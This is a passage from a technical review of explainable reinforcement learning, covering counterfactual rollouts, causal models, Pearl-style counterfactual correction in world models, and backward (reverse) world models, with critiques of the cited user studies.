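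The low scores are also puzzling, because Amitai and colleagues describe both single explanations as better than random, yet guessing between two rewards should give about 0.5 unless the questions offered more answers. Whatever the baseline was, the videos of two futures did not make the agent's preferences obvious. A car may end up in the right-hand lane because the agent prefers that lane or because it has just changed lanes, and a video doesn't show which. The bars distinguish these reasons but don't show how the preference affects the car's driving.

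Participants didn't prefer the explanation that helped them most, so choosing a design by preference alone would have led to the wrong choice. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last. One called the combination "too confusing". In the first study, the group with no explanation had the lowest score but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, although none of the satisfaction differences were significant.

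*ACTER* (2024) used the same kind of driving task but explained crashes by showing how different earlier actions could have changed the outcome. Participants saw crashes with these explanations and answered 10 test questions. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose and correct the failures. The task required them to connect several states and actions with a result, which is harder than comparing two short clips.

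### Saying which reward made the difference

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also start from two futures, but describe the difference between them in a sentence. Suppose a robot gets a penalty near some stairs and has learned to take the long way round. Its action values show that the route past the stairs is worth less, but not that the stairs are the reason, because training has combined every reward and penalty into one number.

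To recover them, the researchers train an additional network, an *influence predictor*, for each source of reward while the agent is learning. It is trained towards this target:

$$U_c(s_t, a_t) = |r^{c}_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1}, a')$$

This resembles the Q-learning target, but it includes only the rewards from source $c$ and ignores their sign. A high value near the stairs therefore means that the stairs matter there, but not whether they are good or bad. When a user asks about a different action, the system generates the agent's trajectory and the counterfactual one, averages each influence along both, and fills in a template. The explanation might be that going up leads through a region near the stairs and going down is safer. The method needs a simulator or a world model to generate the trajectories, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues used a simulator to keep the experiment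 simple.

The researchers tested the method with 81 participants in a small grid world. An agent had to reach a green square while avoiding some of the coloured shapes, and participants predicted whether it would go up or down without being told which shapes were dangerous. In the first round, the researchers made the prediction wrong whichever direction a participant chose, so everyone began with something to correct. Only the next two rounds counted.

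| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 85.71% |
| Average action values of the two paths | 66.67% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 63.16% |
| None, only the correct answer | 55.00% |

Each group had about 20 people, and these percentages correspond to 18 of 21 in the best group and 11 of 20 in the group without an explanation. The paper reports a significant difference only between those two groups (p < 0.05). The printed statistics don't quite match this, since a χ² of 4.404 with three degrees of freedom gives p ≈ 0.22. With one degree of freedom, which is usual for comparing two groups, p is about 0.04. The printed degrees of freedom are probably a mistake, but the evidence is modest either way.

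Participants also rated the experiential explanations as easier to understand, at 4.38 out of 5 against 3.28 for the action values and 3.0 for the heatmap. This is not surprising, because the experiential explanation identified the dangerous shape, which participants had to work out. The action-value explanation gave them averages of 9.85 for one path and 9.69 for the other. The study supports naming the cause in words, but it can't show that influence predictors are the best way to find it.

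The sentence also has to be true of the agent. Combined, the influence predictors correctly predicted the agent's next action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was strong. The researchers later built 15 predictors for Crafter. The combined values of these predictors closely followed the agent's own, but the researchers report no results from people in Crafter.

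### Causal models of the environment

A rollout shows a sequence of events but leaves the viewer to work out why one follows another, while a causal model represents those connections explicitly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) presents a causal model for an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The model has nine variables, including the numbers of workers, barracks and destroyed enemy units. The researchers draw arrows between variables by hand and label each arrow with the action through which one variable affects the other. Regression models trained on the agent's replay buffer then estimate how strongly each variable affects the next.

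To explain an action, the method follows the arrows from that action to a reward and keeps the first and last links. For a why-not question, it does the same for the counterfactual action and mentions only what differs, in line with Lipton's Difference Condition. For example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The agent has one depot, but the model calculates that three would be best before building barracks. The method answers that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

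The user study had 120 participants, split evenly among four conditions. All watched clips of the game, and three groups could also ask why or why not and receive an explanation. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" one point and a wrong answer none.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
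| Causal model | 10.90 |
| Causal model with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables, without the causal chain | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal model did significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either. Anyone could have scored 8 by answering "I don't know" every time, so people without an explanation had learned very little from the clips. The gain of 2.4 points equals slightly more than one extra correct prediction in eight.

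Participants found the causal explanations more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable explanations, but did not report significantly better understanding. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. One possible reason, Madumal and colleagues suggest, is that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

Drawing the causal arrows by hand limits the method to environments that somebody already understands. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) shows how to learn them. The method draws an arrow from one variable to another if the first still carries information about the second once all the other variables are known. It then trains networks to predict each variable from its causes. To explain an action, it uses this world model to simulate several steps under the policy and keeps the paths that lead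 to a reward. When the same model is used to train the agent, the explanation comes from the predictions that shaped the policy.

In another StarCraft task, where the agent had to produce as many soldiers as possible, the method correctly found that depots allow barracks to be built and that barracks produce soldiers. But it found no arrow from workers to money, even though workers earn money in the game. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had seldom tried building more workers, so its data contained too little evidence of the effect. A developer can learn from the missing arrow what the agent failed to explore, but a beginner might conclude that workers are useless.

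Yu and colleagues' method recovered 99.3% of the true causal links in a test environment with deliberately misleading correlations, but they didn't test the explanations on people. Somebody must first divide the environment into named variables, so the method can't start from a robot's camera images.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object that arrows tied to actions can be too obvious to be useful. If attacking units can only attack, an arrow from those units to the damaged enemy base shows viewers only what they could already see in the game. Their method uses the number of units of each type. For every pair of these numbers, it estimates from recordings of the trained agent how a change in one affects the other when the rest are held fixed. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. One graph linked more barracks to more long-range units,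 and more long-range units to fewer heavy enemy units.

The accuracy of these estimates depends on which variables the researchers recorded, because an unrecorded cause could add a false arrow to the graph. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as proxies for the policy's behaviour, not as a record of how the agent reaches its decisions.

Eight people with more than seven years of experience with strategy games predicted what would happen a few steps later, sometimes using the causal graph and sometimes using SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. With SHAP values, they could also look back at earlier states. They answered correctly in 8 of 8 cases with the graph and 4 of 8 with SHAP values. The researchers did not design the study for statistical comparison. Even if all 16 answers were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about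 8% of the time.

On average, the experts rated the graphs above 4 out of 5 for trust and for most measures of explanation quality. One expert was initially confused by two unit types that each reduced the other, and needed help to see this as a trade-off in production. People with less experience might need much more help.

### Where the futures come from

The explanations differ in how they obtain their predictions, and this affects what a user study can tell us about world models.

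| Method | Source of the predictions | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Wenninghoff | learned world model | prototype, with user studies planned |
| Wenninghoff and Schwammberger | learned world model | goal-oriented tasks |
| Barker and Leonetti | learned world model | match between descriptions and outcomes |
| Yu and colleagues | learned causal world model | recovery of known causal links |
| Naderi and colleagues | value function, no rollout | order of values in edited states |
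| Madumal and colleagues | hand-drawn causal graph with learned equations | 120 people |
| Amitai and colleagues | simulator | 115 and 49 people |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | simulator | 81 people |
| Zhang and colleagues | causal graph fitted to recordings | 8 experts |

Of the methods tested with people, Madumal and colleagues' set of equations comes closest to a learned world model, and it covers nine variables whose connections the researchers supplied. COViz and the experiential explanations used simulators, which compute the alternative correctly by definition. If COViz shows the red car hitting a lorry, the car would have hit it in that simulator. A learned model might leave out the lorry and so teach participants something false about the road, and a test of what they know about the agent's preferences might not reveal the error.

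A wrong prediction, like the milk in the empty fridge, can help explain the robot's behavior. But it misleads an owner who asks what would have happened at the table and takes the answer as a fact about the kitchen. A display would need to make clear whether it shows what the robot expected or what would really have happened, and none of these user studies tested whether people can tell the difference.

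## Is a simulated alternative what would really have happened?

Suppose the coffee robot has opened the fridge and found it empty, and its owner asks what would have happened if it had driven to the table instead. The empty fridge affects the answer because it makes the milk more likely to be somewhere else in the kitchen. An ordinary rollout doesn't use this evidence, and predicts what usually happens in kitchens that looked like this one until the robot turned towards the fridge.

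That prediction is about kitchens in general, but the owner asked about this kitchen on this particular morning. The two answers can differ even if the world model is as accurate as possible.

### A boat in a current

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates the difference between a simulated alternative and what would really have happened with a boat whose world model doesn't have the current as an input. Suppose, for example, that the model predicts the boat will get 10 m closer to the harbour on heading A and 6 m closer on heading B. These are averages over the currents the boat might meet. The boat takes heading A and gets only 7 m closer because the current is against it. How much closer would it have got on heading B?

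An ordinary rollout for heading B still predicts 6 m. But the current on this trip left the boat at 7 m, 3 m short of the 10 m average for the heading it took, and the same current would have been present on heading B. Keeping that current gives 7 + (6 − 10) = 3 m for B.

This calculation follows a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, apply to recorded car journeys. It has three steps:

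1. Infer the hidden circumstances from what happened. The boat fell 3 m short, so the current was against it.
2. Change the action from A to B.
3. Predict again, with the hidden circumstances held fixed.

Pearl calls the first step *abduction*. An ordinary rollout skips it. In symbols, let $w$ be the hidden circumstances, $H$ the history up to the choice, $F$ what happened afterwards, and $a^\diamond$ the counterfactual action. Both methods average the same predictions $p(Y \mid w, a^\diamond)$ over possible circumstances, but they weight the circumstances differently:

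$$\text{rollout: } \int p(Y \mid w, a^\diamond)\,p(w \mid H)\,dw \qquad \text{counterfactual: } \int p(Y \mid w, a^\diamond)\,p(w \mid H, F)\,dw$$

An accurate rollout is also a correct counterfactual if $F$ adds no information about the circumstances beyond what $H$ already provides. This holds in a board game with no hidden information and no dice, for example.

The boat calculation assumes that the current has the same effect on both headings. This is true of a uniform current, which carries the boat equally far whichever way the boat points. But suppose there was no unusual current, and the boat fell short because a worn engine delivered only 70% of its power. On heading B it would then have covered 70% of 6 m, or 4.2 m. The predictions and the observed 7 m are the same in both cases, but the answers differ by 1.2 m.

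### Two models that agree on every prediction

More recordings would not always be enough to tell which story is right. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves this with two very small models. Let U, a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, stand for the hidden circumstances. In Model 1, the outcome is U whichever of two possible actions the robot takes. In Model 2, the outcome is U after the first action and −U after the second.

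A bell curve centred on zero is symmetric, so −U is distributed exactly like U. The two models therefore give every outcome of every action the same probability. We can't tell from any set of recordings which model is right, because each recording contains only one action. But if the robot takes the first action and the outcome is 2, the second action would also have led to 2 according to Model 1, and to −2 according to Model 2.

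The average effect of switching actions is zero in both models. Switching never changes the outcome in Model 1, while in Model 2 it nearly always does, but the gains and losses cancel out over many events. Someone asking whether the robot's choice caused a particular accident would therefore get a different answer from each model.

Some generative world models turn random noise into a predicted future, so one could recover the noise behind the real outcome and reuse it with another action. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that this doesn't remove the ambiguity, because training doesn't determine which noise under one action corresponds to which noise under another. A model's accuracy on recorded data is therefore no evidence that its counterfactual prediction is right.

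The missing information has to come from outside the recordings, either from a simulator that can replay the same event with a different action or from another source such as knowledge of the physics. Recordings can still reveal some violations of the assumption in the boat example. If outcomes vary much more after one action than after another, the disturbance can't have the same effect on both. Equal variation doesn't confirm the assumption, though, and Model 2 is a counterexample.

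Yang and colleagues design a system for robots that handle objects. In their example, a gripper pushes a red block into a blue one. The system would estimate hidden properties such as mass and friction from how the blocks moved. To predict what would have happened if the robot had grasped the red block instead, it would keep those estimates but recalculate which objects touch. During training, it would also convert each imagined outcome back to the original action and check that the real outcome reappears. This check alone can't show whether an imagined outcome is what would really have happened, since Model 2 would pass it by turning 2 into −2 and then back into 2. The paper describes planned experiments and reports no results.

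### The car from the side street

Zhang and colleagues note that the developers of driving world models such as Vista and Drive-WM have described their generated futures as counterfactual. In a typical case, a recording shows a car emerging from a side street, and the task is to generate what the camera would have filmed if the recording vehicle had accelerated. The other car would still have emerged, but a model that receives only the earlier frames and the new route has no information that it was coming.

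Recordings of real driving can't show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently, so the researchers used a driving simulator called CARLA. They ran each scene once as recorded, once with the new action, and once with the new action but without the other vehicle's manoeuvre. This gave 186 cases, each with a second of video to predict. A prediction scores 0 if it resembles the new-action run without the manoeuvre, and 1 if it matches the new-action run with it.

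Vista's ordinary predictions scored 0.38, and those of another model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.31. Many of the videos looked fluent but left out the other car or put it in the wrong place.

The researchers then supplied the missing evidence without retraining either model. Their program estimates the depth of each recorded pixel, places the pixels in a 3D scene, and moves the camera to where it would have been in the alternative. The world model fills in only what the recording doesn't show. The scores rose to 0.70 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld, but they were already 0.68 and 0.67 before the world models filled the gaps, so nearly all of the gain came from the transferred pixels. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary predictions lack information about the episode, but weaker evidence about whether the world models can use that information themselves.

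It also covers an easy kind of counterfactual, in which the other vehicles follow a script and don't react to the change. That is plausible for about a second, but the coffee robot's trip to the table would take much longer, and the robot would move things on the way.

### Correcting a prediction with the real outcome

*Counterfactual World Models* turns the boat calculation into a general rule. Here μ is the model's ordinary prediction and $z_{t+1}$ is the outcome that really followed action $a_t$:

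$$\hat z^{\,\diamond}_{t+1} = z_{t+1} + \mu(z_t, a_t^\diamond) - \mu(z_t, a_t)$$

The rule needs only two predictions from an existing model and no further training. Any error that the two predictions share cancels out. If the boat model's predictions for both headings were 2 m too optimistic, at 12 m and 8 m, the answer would still be 7 + (8 − 12) = 3 m. An error in only one prediction would change the answer by the full amount of that error.

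The paper justifies the rule on the grounds that a current and an engine act as separate forces. Over a short time, each changes the other's effect only slightly, through the small movement it has already caused. Under this and some further conditions, the share of the disturbance's effect that the rule does not explain shrinks with the square of the time step, so halving a short step cuts that share to about a quarter.

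The experiments used joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict a compressed code of the next image rather than the image itself. Separately trained networks estimated physical quantities, such as joint angles, from the codes. The tests ran in simulators, which could replay each event with the same hidden disturbance but a different action. The score is the percentage of the variation in these true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explain. Always predicting the average outcome scores 0%, and worse predictions score below zero.

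On four simulated tasks, including a robot hand and a ball on a string, ordinary predictions explained 38–46% and corrected ones explained 86–96%. Even a predictor with the true simulator explained only about 50% without the real outcome. When the researchers swapped in outcomes from other events, the corrected score fell to 6% or less, so the gain came from information in the outcome about that particular event. A fifth task, an underwater vehicle, needed 16 times as much data to reach 90–94%.

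The paper also tested whether the corrected model could find, after the event, an action that would have reached a goal. This is close to what the coffee robot's owner wants to know after a failure. The model succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% without the correction. A planner that knew the hidden disturbance always succeeded, so there is still much room for improvement.

The rule fails where its assumption fails:

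| What the model could not see | Ordinary prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A load on the robot hand's palm | 39–40% | 87–89% |
| A fault that scales the hand's commands, like a worn motor | 41–42% | −13 to −12% |
| A disturbance that decides whether a pusher touches a block | 20–39% | −44 to 6% |

The last row uses exact averages from the simulator, so a better-trained model would not have helped. This row is also the most worrying for household robots, which spend much of their time touching things. A centimetre can determine whether a gripper closes around a carton or knocks it over, and we can learn little about which would have happened from the difference between two average predictions.

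The rule also doesn't work on pixels, which is a problem for anyone who wants to show people a picture. Adding the difference between two predicted images to a photograph of the boat leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat. The rule has to correct the codes or quantities like position, and a decoder would then have to draw the result.

### Keeping the obstacles in a game

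*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) generates images of simulated alternatives in Chrome Dino, a game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds that appear at random. Its world model is a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. To show what a jump would have done, the method recovers the noise that would have produced the real next image, then generates a new image from that noise with "jump" as the action.

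In the resulting images, the obstacles stayed much closer to those in the real game, with a pixel error of 2.34 compared with 9.57 when the model generated the next image from scratch. A viewer can therefore see the effect of the jump without having to work out why a cactus has moved.

Agents trained with these counterfactuals hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with ordinary predictions. The second rate varied so much across the 15 training runs (±14.1) that a few bad runs could account for much of the gap.

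Kim and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models can fit the same game, as in the example with U and −U. They prove that this doesn't bias training, because any of these models gives the right result on average when its counterfactuals are exact. That proof doesn't cover an explanation of a single event. The owner wants to know what would have happened that morning, and a model that is right on average over many mornings can still be wrong about that one.

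### Errors that add up

Even an accurate model can lack information, and real models also make mistakes. A rollout feeds each mistake into the next prediction. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.98 and the errors are independent, the chance that all 15 steps of a rollout are right is 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.74. For 45 steps, the chance is about 0.40.

It is optimistic to assume that the model's errors are independent in a counterfactual. Once the simulated robot is in a place that the real one never visited, the model has less relevant data and its next error becomes more likely. But many errors are harmless, such as showing a cupboard in the wrong shade of white when the robot is looking for the milk inside.

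A model can also predict states well but get the effects of actions wrong. For example, a boat model that predicts 8 m on either heading is only 2 m off the correct average each time, but it misses the effect of changing heading. The correction rule would then give 7 + (8 − 8) = 7 m for heading B. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly notes that video generators can produce strikingly realistic futures without correctly representing what an action changes.

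Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a direct measure of this. They change an action slightly and compare the predicted change in the outcome, $\hat\Delta$, with the true change, Δ:

$$AP = \frac{\|\hat\Delta - \Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|}$$

A perfect model scores 0, and a model that ignores the action scores 1. The researchers took TD-MPC2, an existing world model for robots, and retrained its prediction network on different collections of 100,000 interactions. One collection contained only successful demonstrations, and another contained similar demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The two versions predicted states about equally well, but the version trained on noisy actions was better at predicting the effect of a changed action, by about 16% in a cube-pushing task and about 48% in a peg-insertion task.

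These early results come from two tasks, but they matter for explanations because a well-trained agent mostly repeats what works. Its recent experience therefore resembles the successful demonstrations and contains few of the actions an owner would ask about. The usual tests of prediction error could miss a world model's poor predictions for those actions, which would make the explanation wrong. Gaggar and colleagues' measure would detect the problem, but it requires resetting the environment to the same state, which so far limits it to simulators.

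### Finding the error that mattered

After a failure, a developer may find hundreds of moments when the world model and the real world disagreed. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, look for the few that caused the failure. In their main example, an agent normally won the video game Pong with 21 points, but it scored only 15 when the researchers blacked out its screen at 15 moments. Only two of the blackouts caused the drop. One of them, at step 536, did not affect the score until about step 600.

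The method replays the game but replaces what happened at some steps with what the world model predicts. If the score recovers, at least one of those steps mattered. Testing every combination of steps would be impossible, so the method starts with large blocks, discards those that make no difference, and keeps splitting the rest. It then divides the blame among the remaining steps using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

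In Pong, the method found the harmful blackouts in every test. It needed 28 replays for a run of 100 steps and 156 for a run of 3,000. A version without the division into blocks needed 750 replays for 100 steps and failed on the longest runs. SHAP, which also uses Shapley values but treats the steps as unconnected inputs, succeeded reliably only on the shortest runs.

The researchers introduced all of these errors, using the normal game as the world model and the altered game as the real world. The experiments therefore didn't test a learned model with thousands of small, related mistakes. The method's guarantee also assumes that the harmful errors are few and don't cancel each other out. In the coffee robot example, the method should identify the moment when the fridge door opened, because replacing the real empty shelf with the predicted milk would let the robot finish the coffee.

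### True to the world or true to the agent

The predicted carton accurately shows what the agent's model expected, even though the fridge was empty. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the agent's model or to the real environment, and improving one kind of faithfulness can reduce the other. Suppose an engineer uses a better world model, trained in hundreds of kitchens, only to generate the robot's explanations. The new model may correctly predict an empty shelf, but that prediction would no longer help explain why the robot drove to the fridge.

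Pearl's first step has a similar effect, because it uses information that the agent didn't have when it acted. Suppose the boat has to stop at a buoy 6 m closer to the harbour. Its autopilot expects to get 10 m closer on heading A and 6 m closer on heading B, so it chooses B. The current leaves it 3 m short of the buoy. With the same current, heading A would have taken it 10 − 3 = 7 m closer, only 1 m past the buoy. Heading A would have been better, although the autopilot had no reason to choose it.

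| The owner asks | Heading A | Heading B |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the boat choose B? | 10 m expected | 6 m expected |
| Would A have been better? | 7 m with the same current | 3 m observed |

The two rows are correct answers to different questions. If the owner sees only the second row, choosing B looks like a blunder, when it was a reasonable decision followed by bad luck. If the owner sees only the first row, they may believe that A would have overshot the buoy by 4 m.

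Gaggar and colleagues argue that a world model can be reliable for auditing an agent only if it accurately captures the effects of actions. This holds for judging whether another action would have worked. But finding out what the agent expected requires the model the agent learned, including its mistakes, which a more accurate model would hide.

Even a prediction from the agent's own model may not have influenced its choice, since some agents, like DreamerV3, act without using a rollout. If an agent does plan with its model, a developer could test for this influence by altering the predicted outcome and checking whether the agent chooses differently. The accuracy measures in these papers compare predictions with the world, so a perfect score on any of them wouldn't show whether a prediction influenced the choice.

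## How can a world model be run backwards?

The coffee robot's owner finds the fridge empty and asks what would have had to be different for the robot to pick up the milk. The answer is an earlier state, which a forward world model can't provide.

A forward model usually can't be inverted directly, because several earlier states can lead to the same later state. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of an agent next to a wall. The agent may have just stepped up to the wall, or it may have been there already and bumped into it. A forward model can predict the final position with certainty from either starting point, but nobody can tell from that position where the agent started. A reverse model therefore has to give each possible earlier state a probability.

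### Counting the ways to arrive

Suppose the robot's training had been a little more varied. The milk was usually on the top shelf of the fridge but sometimes on the bottom shelf, where the robot often failed to reach for it. Whenever the robot did pick up the carton, from either shelf, the fridge ended up empty and the carton ended up in the gripper. That result and the action "pick up the milk" are therefore not enough to determine which shelf the carton was on.

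Say the records cover 1,000 occasions when the robot stood at the open fridge. On 900 of them the milk was on the top shelf, and the robot picked it up 855 times (95%). On the other 100 it was on the bottom shelf, and the robot picked it up 20 times (20%). So 875 records end with the carton in the gripper, and in 855 of them it came from the top shelf. Given that the carton is in the gripper, the probability that it came from the top shelf is therefore about 0.98, and the probability that it came from the bottom is about 0.02.

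Bayes' rule turns this count into a formula. Pick one recorded step at random. The probability that it starts in state s, continues with action a and ends in state s′ is

$$P(s' \mid s, a)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;d(s)$$

Here d(s) is how often the state s occurred in the data, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy that gathered the data chose a in that state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a then led to s′. To get the probability of s when a and s′ are known, divide by the same product added up over every possible earlier state:

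$$p(s \mid s', a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,d(s)}{\sum_{\tilde s} P(s' \mid \tilde s, a)\,\pi(a \mid \tilde s)\,d(\tilde s)}$$

| Where the milk was | P | π | d | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top shelf, its usual place | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.98 |
| Bottom shelf, after somebody moved it | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Of the three terms, only P describes the physics of the kitchen, and it is the one a forward world model learns. If the action could never lead from a state to s′, P is zero, so the product is zero and that state is ruled out. Here P is 1 for both shelves, so the whole difference, about 43 to 1, comes from the other two terms. The milk was on the top shelf nine times as often, and the robot was 4.75 times as likely to pick it up from there.

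### The agent's habits change the answer

*Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, 2020) shows that the policy stays in the formula even when the model is given the agent's action, because the action is evidence about the state. If a robot mostly reaches for cartons on the top shelf, then seeing it reach makes it more likely that the carton was there.

A forward model doesn't depend on the agent's policy in this way. Closing the gripper around a carton has the same effect whether the robot does it often or rarely, although a model will learn rare cases less well. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* that the correct answer for a forward model therefore stays fixed while the agent learns, whereas that for a reverse model changes with the policy.

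In the fridge example, suppose the robot acts at random early in training and reaches for the milk 25% of the time on either shelf. The correct probability for the top shelf is then 0.90. By the end of training it has risen to 0.98, even though the kitchen hasn't changed. A replay buffer with equal amounts of data from both periods gives 0.96, which is wrong for both the untrained and the trained robot. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this problem by gathering their data with a fixed policy, and they consider how exactly to define such a model an open question. A fixed policy isn't an option if the reverse model trains alongside an agent that is still learning.

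This dependence is partly useful for explanations, because the owner is asking about this robot, and a model that didn't account for the robot's habits would treat the two shelves alike.

The term d(s) is more restrictive. In the original story, the milk was never on the kitchen table during training, so d is zero for that scene and the formula gives it a probability of zero, even though a robot at the table could pick up a carton. A neural network won't output exactly zero for every scene missing from its training data, but it has no examples of such scenes to learn from. The reverse model can therefore show the owner how the fridge used to look, but probably not a new arrangement that would work just as well.

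### Going back more than one step

A reverse model can take its own output as input to reach further into the past, just as a forward model does to produce a rollout. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) prove in *AI in a vat* that this gives exactly the right probabilities for a whole run if and only if the next state and the action leading to it together contain everything that the run's actions can reveal about the earlier state.

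The wall violates this condition. Suppose the robot is against the wall after driving forward. If its ten previous actions were also "drive forward", it was probably already at the wall before the last action. If it had been backing away from the wall, the last action probably brought it back. A model that receives only the last action can't use this evidence.

The condition holds when the later state and the action leave only one possible earlier state. For example, if we know which way a robot faces after it turns 90 degrees on the spot, we also know which way it faced before.

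Rosas and colleagues consider how people who test an AI agent in a simulated world could trace a bad outcome to its origin. Where exact reversal is impossible, they suggest estimating the starting state from the full record of actions and observations. For the robot at the wall, that record would include the ten earlier actions. This method estimates the actual past, but the coffee robot's owner already knows that the shelf was empty and wants a past that didn't happen.

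### Backward models as an aid to learning

Backward models were used long before they were applied to explanations. According to Aminmansour and colleagues, a method called prioritized sweeping used them in 1993. When the agent finds that a state is worth more than it had estimated, the method looks up which states lead there and corrects their values next. With this method, the coffee robot would need fewer runs to spread value back from the finished coffee to the fridge.

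*Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea with a neural network. The researchers assume that the agent knows its goal from the start. The network receives a later state and an action and predicts the change between the earlier state and the later one. Subtracting that change gives the earlier state:

$$\hat s_t = s_{t+1} - b(s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Predicting the change in state is easier than predicting the whole state. One step to the right changes an agent's position by the same amount anywhere on an open grid, so what the network learns near the start is still useful near the goal. The agent simulates several steps back from the goal and adds them to its replay buffer as if they had happened. The agent's advantage over a standard form of deep Q-learning grew with grid size on square grids of 5 to 20 cells a side.

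The network often makes mistakes early on. It may show the agent walking through walls that the agent hasn't discovered yet. The researchers argue that these mistakes still help, because they draw the agent towards the goal until it meets the wall, and the model then learns that the wall is there.

The model in *Recall Traces* (Goyal, Brakel and colleagues, 2018) starts from a valuable state and predicts which action led to it, rather than being given the action. It then predicts the earlier state from that action and the later state. Repeating this produces a trace that ends in the valuable state, and the policy learns to imitate it. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the agent covered more than 63% of the maze after 155 training steps, compared with 275 without the traces.

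Goyal and colleagues trained the model only on the agent's best runs, so π and d in the Bayes formula describe those runs rather than the agent's usual behaviour. In the fridge example, such a model would show where the milk was on mornings that ended in coffee, which might suit an owner who wants coffee. The researchers also limited the traces to 10–50 steps, depending on the task, because longer ones were more likely to stray from what the agent could do from its real starting point.

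Chelu and colleagues asked when planning backwards is better than planning forwards. They built artificial chains of states, varying how many states lead into the next level and how many lead out. Backward planning estimated values better when 500 states narrowed to 50 and then to 5, because learning something new about one state at the narrow end corrects the estimates for many earlier states. Forward planning was better when 5 states widened to 50 and then to 500. In a separate navigation task, random transitions harmed learning less with a backward model than with a forward one.

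Having many paths to one outcome helps learning but makes explanation harder. If hundreds of different kitchens could have led to a carton in the gripper, a single picture shows only one of them, including details that don't matter.

Invented states also do less harm in learning than in explanation. Aminmansour and colleagues describe how a forward model can mislead an agent by predicting an impossible kitchen that the agent happens to value highly. The agent then raises the value of the real state that supposedly leads there, and starts to behave badly. If a backward model invents the kitchen, the error can stay in the imagined state, which the agent may never visit. Their method simulates backwards from real states and always ends its value estimates in a real state. It coped with an imperfect model in a test environment where three other variants failed. This protection is lost when a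 reverse model is used for explanation, because the owner is shown the invented kitchen.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites evidence that backward models also generalise better than forward ones when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. These results all measure how well agents learn, not whether a person would find the generated past states believable or useful.

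Most recent work on world models still predicts forwards in time. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes world modelling in agents as "overwhelmingly prospective", and its own method infers which action the agent took rather than its earlier state. To improve its model's latent states, *Σ-LeWM* (2026) trains a network to predict the earlier state from the later state and the action. The robot then plans with the forward model alone, so the predicted earlier states are not shown to anyone.

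### Training the Georgia Tech model

Singh and colleagues wanted people to see it. They left the design of DreamerV3's world model largely as it was and changed the data, so that "next" in the recordings means "previous" in time. The procedure is:

1. Take stretches of experience from the agent's replay buffer and make a copy of them.
2. Remove the rewards and the signals for whether the episode continues.
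3. Reverse the order of each stretch, so that it starts with the latest image.
4. Shift the actions, so that each image comes with the action that led to it.
5. Train a second world model on the result, alongside the forward one.

The shift is necessary because the replay buffer stores each image with the action that followed it. After step 3, the image of the carton in the gripper would still come with whatever the robot did next, which says little about the fridge. The table shows two steps of a successful run after the reversal:

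| Image the model receives | Action stored with it | Action after the shift | Image to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton in the gripper, empty fridge | Turn to the counter | Pick up the milk | Open fridge with milk |
| Open fridge with milk | Pick up the milk | Open the door | Closed fridge |

In the notation for DreamerV3, with "rev" for the reverse model, one step back looks like this:

$$h^{\text{rev}}_{t} = f(h^{\text{rev}}_{t+1}, z^{\text{rev}}_{t+1}, a_t) \qquad \hat z^{\text{rev}}_{t} \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h^{\text{rev}}_{t}) \qquad \hat x^{\text{rev}}_{t} \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h^{\text{rev}}_{t}, \hat z^{\text{rev}}_{t})$$

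The reverse model reads the recordings from the end, so its summary $h$ covers what happened afterwards.

As in the forward model, training brings the codes made with and without an image closer together. The only other training loss is the difference between the decoded image and the recorded one. The reverse model does not predict reward, presumably because no policy is trained inside it. It has 25 million parameters, as many as the forward model, and was trained on samples 65 steps long.

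The network learns the combined effect of the three terms in the Bayes formula from the recordings, so Singh and colleagues never calculate the terms themselves. In the fridge example, the recordings would contain 855 cases with the milk on the top shelf and 20 with the milk on the bottom, and the network would learn to predict the top shelf nearly every time.

### From the owner's action to a picture

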